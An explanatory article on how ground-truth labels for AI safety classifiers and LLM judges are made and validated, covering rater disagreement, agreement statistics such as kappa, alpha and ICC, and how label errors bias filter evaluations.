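# Establishing ground-truth labels for AI safety constraints

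## What a reference label is and what it stands for

Companies that run AI chatbots use other trained models to detect harmful output. A content filter scores each reply, a cost model scores replies during training, and an LLM judge (a large language model prompted to rate outputs) writes a verdict. These scores and verdicts are learned safety signals, meaning outputs of a trained model that developers take as an indication of harm. Because a signal is learned from examples, it can fail in ways its developers did not foresee, so they test it before relying on it. They do this by comparing the signal with a set of verdicts called reference labels. Many papers call these "gold labels" or "ground truth".

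Suppose a company has built a filter that scores every chatbot reply between 0 and 1, and plans to block anything above 0.8. Before release, its engineers collect 1,000 replies and pay people to mark each one harmful or harmless. When they run the filter on the same replies, its result matches the marks on 940 of them. The company can conclude that the filter is right about harm 94 percent of the time only if the marks are right.

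The company cares about the true constraint, which is the safety requirement behind the filter. Here, the requirement is that a reply does not help cause harm. The gap between that requirement and the marks can matter a lot. According to Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026), a safety claim is only as sound as the evaluation behind it, and safety evaluations help determine whether a model is ready to deploy and which safeguards ship with it.

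The rater who assigns a label can be a model. In *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment*, Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026) had Anthropic's model Claude assess the safety of each conversation right after replying, and compared the results with the verdicts of a stronger classifier. Self-assessment flagged 78 percent of the conversations that the classifier flagged as potentially harmful, and 94 percent of the high-priority ones, at a false-positive rate of 1 percent. These figures measure agreement between two models, so misuse that both missed does not affect the 78 percent, and misuse that only self-assessment caught counts as a false positive. TheSECOND case is plausible, because the paper also reports that self-assessment has found large-scale misuse that other methods had not identified.

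### From constraint to label

Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2026), in *Data Annotation as Measurement*, reviewed 132 publications on the quality of labelled data and interviewed ten researchers who had worked on labelling teams. They argue that labelling is a form of measurement and borrow its stages from the social sciences: defining the concept, building an instrument, applying it to each item, and checking the results. For the filter, this means somebody turns the constraint into a written policy, somebody turns the policy into a task on a screen, raters do the task, and the company combines their answers into one label per reply.

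Problems with labels can start with the policy. A rule against "instructions for making weapons" doesn't cover a reply that tells a user which dealers skip background checks, but it does cover a museum's account of how medieval smiths forged swords. A rule can also leave cases open. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (Oesterling, Ren et al., 2026) gives the example of a ban on "offensive language", which leaves it unclear how a rater should label a reply that quotes such language in order to teach about it. BeaverTails and WildGuardMix, two popular public safety datasets, come with safe/unsafe labels but no detailed guidelines for assigning them.

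Designing the rating task also involves choices, above all how much the rater gets to see. In announcing a grant program for research on users' wellbeing, Anthropic points out that advice on diets and workouts suits most people who ask about losing weight but could harm a user with a history of disordered eating. A rater who sees only the final reply cannot tell these users apart. One researcher interviewed by Harvey and colleagues had coded trial transcripts for gender stereotypes. Her team chose to code longer passages instead of single sentences because this would increase agreement between coders. As a result, an insinuation repeated three times in one exchange counted only once, even though the repetition was part of what made it damaging.

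Raters also make plain mistakes because they get tired or scan for keywords instead of reading. People can diverge from a label even with the rule in front of them. *BabelSafe* (2026), a multilingual safety benchmark, used a language model to produce its labels. To check them, the researchers showed each sampled item to ten people, together with the risk category and the relevant rule, and asked whether the item broke the rule. On chatbot responses, individual answers matched the label 72.6 percent of the time, and the majority of the ten matched it on 82.7 percent of responses, with ties counted as failures to match. When the majority didn't match the label, either the model or the people may have misapplied the rule, and the percentages don't show which.

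Taking a majority is one kind of adjudication, the step that turns conflicting ratings into a single label. Adjudication can remove careless errors, but it can also produce a label that no rater gave. Suppose two clinicians give a reply about suicide 1 out of 5 and two others give it 5, because they hold different views of good care. The average is 3, the score of a mediocre reply, though none of the four thinks it is mediocre. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026), a study of mental-health experts rating AI responses, contains the same warning about averaging. Several researchers interviewed by Harvey and colleagues said they believed some of their items were genuinely ambiguous but needed a single gold label anyway because the next step of the project required one.

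Once the engineers load the labels into a spreadsheet, they see only a 0 or a 1 next to each reply. They can't check these labels against the truth, because if the truth were available for every item, nobody would have needed raters. They can catch gross errors (a photo of a tree labeled "strawberry" is wrong even if no one knows the species), and they can compare the labels with those from someone they trust more, but those better labels are proxies too. Two interviewees warned that gold labels that don't represent the underlying concept will systematically fail to expose problems.

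### Reliability and validity

Reliability is how closely repeated ratings of the same items agree, and validity is how well the labels capture the constraint. People easily mistake evidence of reliability for evidence of validity, and the diet case shows what happens when they do.

Suppose the test set contains 200 replies about losing weight. Thirty recommend starvation diets. Another 20 give ordinary, sensible advice to users who had described an eating disorder earlier in the conversation, and we stipulate that the advice is harmful for those users. The remaining 150 are harmless. Three raters see only the final reply. All three flag the 30 starvation diets and pass everything else, and they give the same answers a month later. Their labels are perfectly reliable, but all three raters are wrong about the same 20 replies.

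The company tests two filters against these labels. Filter A reads only the final reply and flags the 30 starvation diets. Filter B reads the whole conversation and flags all 50 harmful replies.

| | Match with the reference labels | Harmful replies caught |
|---|---|---|
| Filter A | 200 of 200 | 30 of 50 |
| Filter B | 180 of 200 | 50 of 50 |

Judged against the labels, A makes no errors and B raises 20 false alarms, so the company releases A. More raters working from the same screen would only have made the company more confident in its choice.

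Where a question has one right answer, low reliability is evidence against validity, because if two raters give different answers, at least one is wrong. High reliability is much weaker evidence for validity, since raters can share a misreading of the concept or follow the same bad instruction. *Beyond Agreement* (Thomas, Borchers and Koedinger, 2025) argues that in educational AI, relying too much on agreement between raters holds back valid labelling. It calls for checking whether a label for a good tutoring move predicts that students learn more, which agreement between raters cannot show.

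Teams keep using agreement mostly because they can compute it without knowing the right answers. They report it as kappa (agreement beyond what chance would produce) or as an intraclass correlation (the share of variation in ratings that comes from real differences between items). Most of the people Harvey and colleagues interviewed reported agreement this way. Some of them also said that high agreement does not imply correct labels, but they felt they needed the number for outsiders to accept their data. Far fewer teams check whether the same rater gives the same label twice. Harvey and colleagues cite Abercrombie and colleagues, who found 56 papers reporting such a check among more than 80,000 in the ACL Anthology, the main archive of language-processing research.

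Anthropic's *What we look for in a wellbeing evaluation* goes beyond agreement among whichever raters are available. It asks researchers to calibrate automated graders against human expert labels and report the agreement, and it lists missing human validation and vague pass/fail criteria among the common faults. This makes the experts' labels the standard, which is an improvement if the experts see the whole conversation and know what they are rating for.

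### What raters are for

The diet example stipulated what would make a label right, but often this isn't clear. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) argues that developers rarely say what role they want raters' judgments to play, and that how to choose raters and handle their answers depends on that role. The paper is about reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a training method that uses people's ratings of outputs to shape a model's behaviour, but the same question arises for a test set.

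Raters may simply extend the designers' judgment. The company's policy team could label all 1,000 replies itself but lacks the time, so it hires people to label them as the team would. The best rater is then whoever best reproduces the team's verdicts, and the team can overrule any label it disagrees with. On this account, it is fair to test raters by comparing their labels with the designers' or with each other's. A majority vote is usually enough to combine the labels, since differences between raters are noise around the designers' view. Coyne's main example is InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model trained with RLHF. The researchers wrote that they were aligning it to their own preferences, and they screened candidate raters with a soft cutoff of 75 percent agreement with them.

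Raters may instead give evidence about something that does not depend on the designers. If the question is whether a drug dose in a reply is toxic, the company should look for raters who know about doses, and it would be irrational to ignore them merely because it had expected another answer. Agreement is again a reasonable sign of quality, because competent people looking at the same fact ought to converge. Voting has a justification here that goes back to the Marquis de Condorcet, the eighteenth-century mathematician. If three raters are each right with probability 0.8, and their errors are independent, the majority is right with probability

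0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.896,

which beats any one of them. With a probability of 0.4 each, the same sum gives 0.352, and the vote makes things worse. Independence matters just as much. The three raters in the diet example made their mistakes together, so voting gained them nothing.

The evidence can also be about what a community thinks. Whether people in some country find a joke offensive is a matter of their opinions, and the obvious way to learn it is to ask a representative sample of them, who need no special qualifications. A few people who are unusually good at judging public opinion might do as well. Disagreement within the sample is not a defect. If 40 percent find the joke offensive, that proportion is the finding, and a majority vote would discard it by converting it into "not offensive". Coyne therefore recommends keeping the proportion, and he rejects both agreement scores and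 designers' gold labels as tests of quality in this case.

In Coyne's remaining account, raters have authority, so the company has a reason to act on their verdict because of who they are, whether or not the verdict is evidence that anything is true. Coyne compares such a group to a small legislature. Its members must be a random or representative draw from the public, and the company must have agreed, at least implicitly, to let them decide. Legislators aren't expected to agree, so the raters shouldn't be judged by how often they do. Screening them against the designers' answers would destroy the independence that their authority depends on. How to combine their votes becomes a question of fairness. Majority rule is a natural starting point, though it is easier to defend to people who lose one vote if they have a chance of winning others. A test set with three crowd workers per reply falls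 far short of these conditions, and a company that calls such labels "the public's view" is claiming an authority that its raters do not have.

Some combinations make sense. A jury's verdict carries weight both because jurors tend to get things right and because the court drew them at random. But Coyne considers it flatly inconsistent to pick raters for their agreement with the designers and then present them as representatives of the public. Vague instructions cause a more common kind of confusion. Raters told only to make sure that outputs are harmless cannot know whether to apply company policy, community standards or personal judgment, and they will guess differently. Coyne suspects that this partly explains the low agreement between raters in much of the field.

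Coyne advises developers to split labelling into separate questions and choose the account that fits each: evidence about facts for medication doses, evidence about community views for offensive words in song lyrics, authority for political controversies, and mostly extension for matters of style. This is inconvenient for a filter with a single harm score, because "harmful" covers both a dangerous dose and a slur, which call for different raters and different ways of counting their ratings. The advice seems sound where the type of question is obvious. It helps least where people dispute the type, as when some think a reply is harmful as a matter of fact and others think it only offends local taste. Coyne concedes that choosing an account is in effect a metaethical choice about what moral standards ultimately rest on.

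### Why raters disagree

Oesterling and colleagues name three causes of disagreement. One is operational failure, which happens when raters misunderstand the task or carry it out badly. In one public dataset of chatbot conversations, some raters marked a conversation unsafe because the user had said something harmful, although the task was to judge the chatbot's reply. The remedy is clearer instructions, better training and quality control.

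Policy ambiguity is a fault in the text that raters work from. Some raters of the same conversations marked a reply unsafe when the chatbot changed the subject instead of refusing or correcting the user. Others objected to friendly follow-up questions on harmful topics. The safety experts who supplied the dataset's gold labels had called both kinds of reply safe, but the policy did not clearly say so, and Oesterling and colleagues acknowledge that the objection to changing the subject has merit. This calls for a better policy, because retraining raters who had read the old one correctly would not help.

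Value pluralism is the disagreement that remains when raters understand both the task and the wording but hold different views of what harm is. Training raters or editing the wording will not remove it unless some raters are told to set their views aside. The remedy is to deliberate about whose views the labels should reflect and whether one label can reflect them all.

A majority vote treats all these cases alike. So do managers who attribute all low agreement to carelessness. Harvey and colleagues describe some who responded to low agreement by rejecting large numbers of raters and refusing to pay them. They also add a useful cause to the list, impossibility, meaning that the item does not contain enough information to decide. Diet advice shown without the surrounding conversation is an example, and the only fix is to show the rater more context or drop the item from the test.

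Ambiguity and pluralism are the hardest pair to separate, because clarifying a policy usually means taking a side. Oesterling and colleagues cite a rule that outputs should "encourage freedom, equality, and a sense of brotherhood". The wording is vague, and any more precise version has to favor one idea of freedom or equality over another. The same problem arises with deflection, on a smaller scale. If the company added a sentence to its policy saying that changing the subject counts as safe, the raters would probably label it that way. Their agreement would show only that they can follow the policy. Those who had thought silence in the face of a hateful remark was harmful might still think so, and they might be right.

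Whether that matters depends on why the company used raters. If they were there to apply the designers' judgment, the added sentence settles the question, because the designers were entitled to decide it. If they were there to show what the public thinks, the company has overridden the opinions it was trying to measure.

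## How agreement between raters is measured

The simplest measure is raw agreement, the share of items to which two raters give the same label. If two raters read the company's 1,000 replies and give the same verdict on 950, raw agreement is 95 percent. Whether that is good depends on how often they would have matched by chance. If each rater had flagged one reply in twenty at random, they would both pass about 90.25 percent of the replies and both flag about 0.25 percent, so they would match on about 90.5 percent.

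Cohen's kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen proposed in 1960, corrects for this luck:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is raw agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected by chance. If one rater flags a fraction p₁ of the replies and the other flags p₂, then pₑ = p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂). Kappa is 1 when the raters always agree and 0 when they agree only as often as they would if each flagged replies at random at their own rate.

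Cohen's kappa measures agreement between two raters who sort the same items into categories. Fleiss' kappa uses the same formula for larger groups, as long as every item gets the same number of ratings. In Fleiss' kappa, the observed agreement, pₒ, is the share of rater pairs who agree on an item, averaged over items. With five raters, a unanimous item scores 1, a 4–1 split scores 0.6 and a 3–2 split scores 0.4. The agreement expected by chance, pₑ, is the sum of the squares of each category's share of all ratings.

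Krippendorff's alpha, named after the communication scholar Klaus Krippendorff, starts from disagreement instead:

α = 1 − Dₒ / Dₑ

Dₒ is the average disagreement between two ratings of the same item. Dₑ is the average disagreement between two ratings drawn at random from the whole pool, regardless of item. The analyst chooses how to measure disagreement. For categories, it is 0 if two ratings match and 1 if they don't. For numerical scores, it is usually the squared difference, and ordered grades such as "mildly harmful" and "very harmful" have their own version. Alpha works with any number of raters and with missing ratings, since every item with at least two ratings counts. This suits crowd work, where each person usually labels only part of the set.

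### Ratings on a scale

When raters give scores, such as harm from 1 to 5, researchers often report the intraclass correlation (ICC). In its most common form it is a ratio of variances:

ICC = V(items) / [V(items) + V(raters) + V(error)]

The intraclass correlation (ICC) for absolute agreement is V(items) / (V(items) + V(raters) + V(error)). V(items) is the variance from real differences between replies, V(raters) is the variance from some raters being harsher overall than others, and V(error) is the remaining variance. The ICC for consistency leaves V(raters) out of the denominator, so differences in overall harshness don't lower it.

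Suppose one rater scores four replies 1, 2, 3 and 4, and another scores them 2, 3, 4 and 5. Their consistency is a perfect 1, but their absolute agreement is 0.77. *Inter-rater agreement in trait judgements from faces* explains that consistency is enough for picking the highest and lowest items, while selecting items above a fixed score requires absolute agreement. If a company blocks every reply scored 4 or more, it would block one of the four using the first rater's scores and two using the second's. LLM judges can show the same gap. In *Beyond Recall* (2026), a study of AI personalization, five models ranked responses in nearly the same order (rank correlations of 0.86 to 0.93), but alpha on their scores was only 0.659.

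The ICC can measure the reliability of one rater's scores or of the mean of several raters' scores. The averaged version is higher because individual errors partly cancel out. If the single-rater ICC is r, the ICC for the mean of k raters is kr / [1 + (k − 1)r]. In *How well do large language models answer postoperative lumbar fusion questions?*, three evaluators scored chatbot answers for people recovering from back surgery. Their patient safety scores had a single-rater ICC of 0.246 and a three-rater ICC of 0.494. *Better Together*, a study of how assessors grade intelligence reports, recommends reporting the version that matches how the ratings will be used. A company that tests its raters in threes but then assigns one rater to each reply should therefore report the single-rater ICC, which would be 0.246 in this example.

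### Why rare harm lowers kappa

Kappa can be low when one label dominates, even if the raters agree on most items. The table shows three pairs of raters. Each pair labelled its own set of 1,000 replies and agreed on 950.

| | Pair 1: harm is rare | Pair 2: harm is common | Pair 3: harm is rare, no shared flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both flag | 20 | 475 | 0 |
| Only the first rater flags | 25 | 25 | 25 |
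| Only the second rater flags | 25 | 25 | 25 |
| Neither flags | 930 | 475 | 950 |
| Raw agreement | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.42 | 0.90 | −0.03 |
| PABAK | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Gwet's AC1 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| Agreement on harmful replies | 0.44 | 0.95 | 0 |
| Agreement on harmless replies | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.97 |

In pair 1, each rater flags 45 of 1,000 replies, so chance agreement is 0.045² + 0.955² = 0.914 and kappa is (0.95 − 0.914) / (1 − 0.914) = 0.42. In pair 2, each rater flags 500, so chance agreement is 0.5 and kappa is 0.90. Alvan Feinstein and Domenic Cicchetti described this pattern of low kappa despite high agreement in 1990, and researchers now call it the kappa paradox.

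Safety data usually look like pair 1, because most of what a chatbot writes is harmless even when people are trying to misuse it. In *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation*, Mishra, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026) collected 41,944 replies from seven open-weight models. About half of the prompts were labeled malicious in their sources, but an LLM judge classified only 3.7 percent of the replies as complying with a malicious request. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) also describes skewed labels as common in safety evaluation, so it reports raw agreement alongside kappa and alpha.

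Kappa can be low on such data even when the raters are good. For example, suppose two raters each catch 95 percent of harmful replies and correctly pass 95 percent of harmless ones, with independent errors. Their kappa is 0.81 if half the replies are harmful, but 0.25 if only 2 percent are.

The kappa of 0.25 still reflects a real problem. When 2 percent of replies are harmful, each of these raters flags 6.8 percent of the set, and only 28 percent of those flags are correct, so their labels are poor evidence about which replies are harmful. Kappa describes how well a pair of raters separates the items in one particular set, so it is not a fixed property of the raters and does not carry over to data with a different share of harmful replies.

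Data from Mishra and colleagues illustrate how much kappa can change with the share of harmful replies. They checked the LLM judge on 1,050 replies. The judge marked 15.5 percent of them harmful, and its kappa with one human rater was 0.825. The published totals imply that the human flagged 138 of the 163 replies the judge marked harmful and passed 864 of the other 887. If the human agreed with the judge at those same two rates across the full corpus, where 3.7 percent of replies are harmful, raw agreement would rise from 95 to 97 percent, but kappa would fall to about 0.65.

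### Proposed repairs

One repair is PABAK, short for prevalence-adjusted bias-adjusted kappa. It replaces the chance term with a fixed 1/k, where k is the number of categories. With two categories it equals 2pₒ − 1, a rescaling of raw agreement, so all three pairs in the table score 0.90. *Reading Between The Lines* (2026), which compares an LLM judge with human annotators on simulated legal interactions, treats a PABAK of 0.70 or more as strong agreement. For a yes/no label, that threshold equals 85 percent raw agreement. A judge that never flagged anything would meet it on any set where the human flags fewer than 15 percent of the items.

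According to *High Agreement and High Prevalence*, the statistician Kilem Gwet traced the paradox to an inadequate formula for expected agreement and designed a replacement that cannot exceed 0.5. With two categories, the chance term of his coefficient, AC1, is 2π(1 − π), where π is the average share of items that the raters flag. For pair 1 this is 2 × 0.045 × 0.955 = 0.086, so AC1 is 0.95. When both raters flag equally often, this chance term is exactly 1 minus kappa's. If raw agreement stays the same, AC1 therefore rises as harm gets rarer, while kappa falls. AC2 extends the method to ordered scales by giving partial credit for near misses.

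PABAK and AC1, the two repairs to kappa, can be high even when raters never agree on which replies are harmful, which is a serious flaw if the labels are meant to identify harm. The two raters in pair 3 never flag the same reply, but their PABAK is 0.90 and their AC1 is 0.95. The thousands of easy, harmless items that lower kappa also raise these two measures. Of the measures computed over the whole set, only kappa distinguishes pair 3 from pair 1.

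Reporting agreement for each class separately avoids this. Agreement on harmful replies is twice the number of replies that both raters flagged, divided by the total number of flags from both raters. For Pair 1 this is 40/90 = 0.44, so when one rater flags a reply, the other also flags it 44 percent of the time. This measure does not correct for chance and can vary widely when there are few harmful replies, so reports should include the counts with it.

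In the study by Mishra and colleagues, two human annotators agreed on 92.6 percent of the 1,050 replies, with a kappa of 0.664 and a PABAK of 0.851. One flagged 161 replies as harmful and the other 103, which implies that both flagged 93 of the same replies. Agreement on the harmful class was therefore 0.70, and both humans flagged only 54 percent of the 171 replies that at least one of them flagged. Mishra and colleagues call Randolph's kappa, a version of PABAK for several raters, the more appropriate measure for such data and report 0.87 for the two humans and the judge together. That value alone does not show how much the humans differed over what to flag.

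A skewed distribution isn't always the explanation for a low score, either. Ford, Van Doren and Dix (2026), in *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs*, had trained annotators rate replies to 726 adversarial prompts on a five-point harm scale. For both GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, about 81 percent of the ratings were "not at all harmful". Yet the measures diverged:

| | GPT-4o | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
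| Ratings of "not at all harmful" | 80.8% | 80.9% |
| Exact agreement | 79.3% | 70.8% |
| Krippendorff's alpha | 0.936 | 0.360 |
| Gwet's AC2 | 0.948 | 0.962 |

Raters gave the two models the same share of harmless ratings, so that share alone cannot explain the gap in alpha. GPT-4o's remaining ratings were spread across all the higher levels, with 5 percent at "extremely harmful". Claude's clustered at "mildly harmful", the second-lowest level, and Ford and colleagues found that raters who disagreed about Claude mostly differed by one level. AC2 gives credit for such small disagreements. GPT-4o's replies were probably also easier to judge, since 63 percent of its ratings were for flat refusals, compared with less than 2 percent for Claude. A reader who saw only AC2 would conclude that raters agreed slightly more about Claude, and would miss that they had trouble telling its harmless replies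 from its mildly harmful ones.

### Values near and below zero

Alpha is negative when two ratings of the same item differ more, on average, than two ratings drawn at random from all the ratings. This can happen because raters hold opposite standards. If one clinician scores two replies 1 and 5, and another scores them 5 and 1, alpha is −0.5.

Alpha can also be negative when the items barely differ. *Multilingual, Multimodal Pipeline for Creating Authentic and Structured Fact-Checked Claim Dataset* (2026) reports an alpha of −0.043 for the coherence of model-written justifications, although 92 percent of the paired ratings were within one point of each other on a ten-point scale. If every text deserves about an 8, there are no real differences between texts for the raters to agree on, and the small differences in their ratings are mostly noise. A slightly negative alpha is therefore not enough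 to conclude that the raters are in conflict without looking at the ratings themselves.

In *Code as a Weapon*, Young and Moody (2026) had five LLM judges sort 6,675 prompts from tests of malicious-code refusal into requests for runnable code and requests for information. Fleiss' kappa was 0.767 overall but slightly negative on four of the eight source collections, where nearly every prompt asked for code. They treat these cases as a failure of the statistic. They propose that researchers flag any collection in which one label covers more than 95 percent of the items, and report raw agreement beside kappa or in its place.

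That reading is too generous for one of the four collections, RedCode. All five judges said "code" on 100 of its 160 prompts, and on each of the other 60 a single judge said "information". Raw agreement is therefore (100 × 1 + 60 × 0.6) / 160 = 0.85. Since 7.5 percent of all the votes were for "information", chance agreement is 0.925² + 0.075² = 0.861, and kappa is −0.08. Perhaps every prompt did ask for code and the dissenters made mistakes, in which case the majority labels are right. But RedCode then provides no evidence, despite the raw agreement of 0.85, that the judges can recognize a request for information.

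Kappa is even harder to interpret when the sample is small. In *SpecEval*, Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues (2025) asked three crowd workers whether 60 chatbot replies complied with OpenAI's published rules for its models. The kappas for the three pairs of workers were 0.226, 0.014 and −0.023. Ahmed and colleagues attribute the low values to the fact that a large majority of replies were compliant, which is possible. If two workers each rejected three of the 60 replies, with no overlap, kappa would be −0.05, and if they shared one rejection, it would be 0.30. But the workers could also have rejected many replies and agreed on them no more often than chance. Raw agreement and the counts for each label would distinguish the two cases, but the paper's appendix on human raters gives only kappas. Ahmed and colleagues also argue that the LLM judges agreed with the workers at least as well as the workers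 agreed with each other, but that standard is easy to meet when the workers' own kappas are this low.

### Where the thresholds come from

Most papers translate their figure into a word, using one of a few published scales.

| Scale | Statistic | Bands |
|---|---|---|
| Landis and Koch | Kappa | 0 or less poor; up to 0.20 slight; 0.21–0.40 fair; 0.41–0.60 moderate; 0.61–0.80 substantial; 0.81 and above almost perfect |
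| Cicchetti | ICC | Below 0.40 poor; 0.40–0.59 fair; 0.60–0.74 good; 0.75 and above excellent |
| Krippendorff | Alpha | 0.667 and above substantial; 0.8 and above high |

The biostatisticians Richard Landis and Gary Koch published their bands in 1977. According to *Homogeneity score test of AC1 statistics and estimation of common AC1*, they admitted that the divisions were arbitrary but recommended them as a useful guideline. Cicchetti's scale comes from guidelines for psychological tests, and Krippendorff's from the analysis of texts and media. Researchers have since applied them in very different fields. *Systematic CT evaluation of reduction and hardware positioning*, for instance, uses Cicchetti's 0.60 as the minimum for surgeons rating scans of repaired heel bones. None of these scales accounts for the consequences of a wrong label in a safety test.

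The description of agreement also depends on which scale is used and how the score is calculated. The patient-safety ICC of 0.494 is "fair" on Cicchetti's scale, but the lumbar fusion study calls it "poor", following Koo and Li. In *Beyond Recall*, the alpha of 0.659 is below Krippendorff's lower threshold, but recalculating it from the same five judges' scores with a standard software package gave 0.668, just above the threshold.

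Terms used to describe kappa values, such as "moderate" and "substantial", can also mislead when applied to another statistic. *A comparison of Cohen's Kappa and Gwet's AC1* reports that, for one pair of clinicians diagnosing schizoid personality disorder, kappa was 0.565 ("moderate") and AC1 was 0.757 ("substantial"). *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* warns against using the Landis and Koch bands for AC1 because its values are not comparable with kappa values. A safety paper that switches from kappa to AC1 and keeps the same terms will usually seem to have better ground-truth labels than before.

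### Agreement on a wrong label

A team can also raise its agreement score by removing the rater who disagrees most. When Young and Moody dropped the judge that disagreed most with the others, Fleiss' kappa rose from 0.767 to 0.832, moving from "substantial" to "almost perfect" agreement. Dropping the judge also changed the majority outcome for 183 prompts, 179 of which were left with no majority. Young and Moody kept the judge because they think its dissent marks prompts that are truly contested.

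Young and Moody's strongest evidence for the labels is that an earlier panel, with no judge in common, had reached nearly the same verdicts (kappa 0.952 on 3,031 shared prompts). This agreement is good evidence that the labels don't depend on one choice of models. Young and Moody also take it as a sign that the distinction between code and information is real. However, both panels had the same instructions and eight examples, so any fault in the instructions would have affected both. Young and Moody also did not compare the labels with human judgments.

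Even unanimous raters can miss the purpose of a rule. Ahmed and colleagues tested OpenAI rules, including one that a model should try to prevent imminent harm, but should disclaim expertise and give only generic advice. In one test prompt, a user's friend has swallowed water and is unconscious beside a pool. An ambulance is on its way, nobody else there knows CPR, and the user asks for the steps. Three chatbots explained them, and all three LLM judges marked every reply as breaking the rule because the instructions were detailed and the disclaimers too weak. Raw agreement was 100 percent, yet Ahmed and colleagues point out that CPR would have helped prevent the imminent harm that the rule addresses.

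## What label errors do to a validation result, and how to correct for them

An agreement score gives a rough idea of how much error a set of labels contains, but not of how that error affects a company's test of its filter. Random mistakes in the labels usually make a good filter look worse than it is, and statisticians can often calculate by how much. Mistakes that the raters and the filter share make the filter look better than it is and are much harder to correct for.

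### Scores and correlations

Suppose three raters score each reply for harm from 1 to 5, and the company correlates their mean score, Y, with the filter's score, X. Each mean has two parts. One is T, the score the reply would get from an unlimited number of similar raters. The other is the random error that comes from asking only three. If this error has nothing to do with the filter's score, it adds nothing to the covariance of X and Y. It does make Y more spread out, and because a correlation is a covariance divided by the spread of both variables, the correlation shrinks. Reliability, R, is the share of Y's variance that comes from T. The standard deviation of Y is therefore that of T divided by √R, which gives

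r(X, Y) = r(X, T) × √R

Charles Spearman published a correction for this shrinkage, known as attenuation, in 1904. His general formula assumes that both variables contain random error, and the observed correlation is then the true one multiplied by √(R_X × R_Y). A filter that always gives the same reply the same score has no random error. Its systematic mistakes are part of what the company wants to measure, so the company should correct only for random error in the labels.

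Adding raters reduces the shrinkage. The mean of k independent ratings has the same variance from T as a single rating, but only 1/k of the error variance. If R₁ is the reliability of one rating, the reliability of the mean is

R_k = V(T) / [V(T) + V(error)/k] = kR₁ / [1 + (k − 1)R₁]

This is the Spearman–Brown formula, which also links the single-rater ICC to the averaged one. Suppose one rating has a reliability of 0.27, close to the 0.246 for patient safety in the lumbar fusion study. The mean of three raters then has a reliability of 0.81/1.54 = 0.526. The square root of that, 0.725, is the correlation that a filter matching T perfectly would have with the three raters' mean. If the company observes a correlation of 0.40, it would estimate the correlation with T as 0.40/0.725 = 0.55. With ten raters, the maximum correlation would rise to 0.89.

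The right form of the ICC depends on whether the same raters score every reply. If the same three raters do, a harsh rater raises every mean by the same amount. That doesn't change a correlation, so the company should use the consistency form. In the earlier example of two raters whose scores always differ by one point, a perfect filter would have a correlation of 1 with their means. The absolute-agreement ICC for those means is 0.87, so a correction based on it would raise the correlation to 1.07, which is impossible.

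In crowd work, different people usually rate different replies. A reply that draws harsh raters gets too high a score, so differences in harshness add noise that the reliability estimate has to count. For example, in *How Humans and LLMs Read Gender into "Gender-Neutral" Physical Descriptions*, Wan, Lin and Kreiss (2026) had each of 304 participants rate a random selection of phrases such as "a defined jawline". They approximated the ceiling on any model's correlation with the average human rating by the square root of a one-way ICC, which counts differences in harshness as noise.

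The correction can fail badly when reliability is low or poorly estimated. Li and Ni (2026), in *Measured or Real?*, took two measures of how hard an image is for a classifier to learn, averaged each over two training runs, and correlated them within each of 100 classes of images. In 70 classes the corrected correlation was above 1 in absolute value, with the largest about 24,000. Some estimated reliabilities were near zero, and dividing by such small numbers can produce huge values. Li and Ni propose correcting only when both reliabilities pass a significance test, and then dividing by the upper ends of their confidence intervals, which limits the size of the correction. In a simulation with 500 items, this reduced the mean squared error from 0.105 to 0.048.

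The filter example is less extreme, but its corrected correlation is still uncertain. If the reliability of a single rating could plausibly be anywhere from 0.15 to 0.40, the corrected correlation could be anywhere from 0.68 down to 0.49. It is still a correlation with T, the view of an unlimited number of similar raters, so it doesn't show whether T tracks harm.

### Unrelated mistakes in yes/no labels

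Suppose 100 of 1,000 replies are harmful. The filter has a sensitivity and specificity of 95 percent, meaning that it flags 95 percent of the harmful replies and passes 95 percent of the harmless ones. The labels have a sensitivity of 90 percent and a specificity of 95 percent. Assume also that the errors are independent, so a reply that the raters mislabel is no more likely than any other of its class to fool the filter. On average, the counts are:

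| | Labelled harmful | Labelled harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful, filter flags | 85.5 | 9.5 | 95 |
| Harmful, filter passes | 4.5 | 0.5 | 5 |
| Harmless, filter flags | 2.25 | 42.75 | 45 |
| Harmless, filter passes | 42.75 | 812.25 | 855 |
| Total | 135 | 865 | 1,000 |

The company sees only the column totals and the filter's flags. Of the 135 replies labelled harmful, the filter flagged 87.75, so it appears to catch 65 percent of harmful replies when it actually catches 95 percent. Of the about 47 replies it appears to have missed, 43 are harmless replies that the raters mislabelled. Its apparent specificity, 94 percent, is almost right.

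Even a perfect filter would appear to catch only 90 of the 135, or 67 percent. A company that required 90 percent detection would reject it. The test also barely distinguishes the perfect filter from one that misses 5 percent of harmful replies.

The distortion grows as harm gets rarer, because there are more harmless replies for the raters to mislabel as harmful. If only 10 of the 1,000 replies were harmful, the same filter and raters would give an apparent detection rate of 19 percent. *Challenges in the real world use of classification accuracy metrics* (Foody and Huang, 2023) points out that sensitivity can vary with prevalence (the share of items that are harmful) when the reference labels contain errors, although many researchers treat the two as independent. Two companies with equally good filters and raters can therefore publish very different detection rates because one tested on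 ordinary traffic and the other on replies to attacks.

### Shared mistakes

Suppose the company trained a different filter on labels from the same raters, and the filter learned to reproduce their labels, including the wrong ones. For any given reply, it has a 95 percent chance of giving the same label as the raters.

| | Apparent detection rate | True detection rate | Apparent specificity | True specificity |
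|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filter with independent errors | 65% | 95% | 94% | 95% |
| Filter that learned the raters' mistakes | 95% | 86% | 95% | 90.5% |

The worse filter looks far better in the test, even though it also raises almost twice as many false alarms per harmless reply. Many of these false alarms fall on replies that the raters had wrongly flagged too, so they count as successes.

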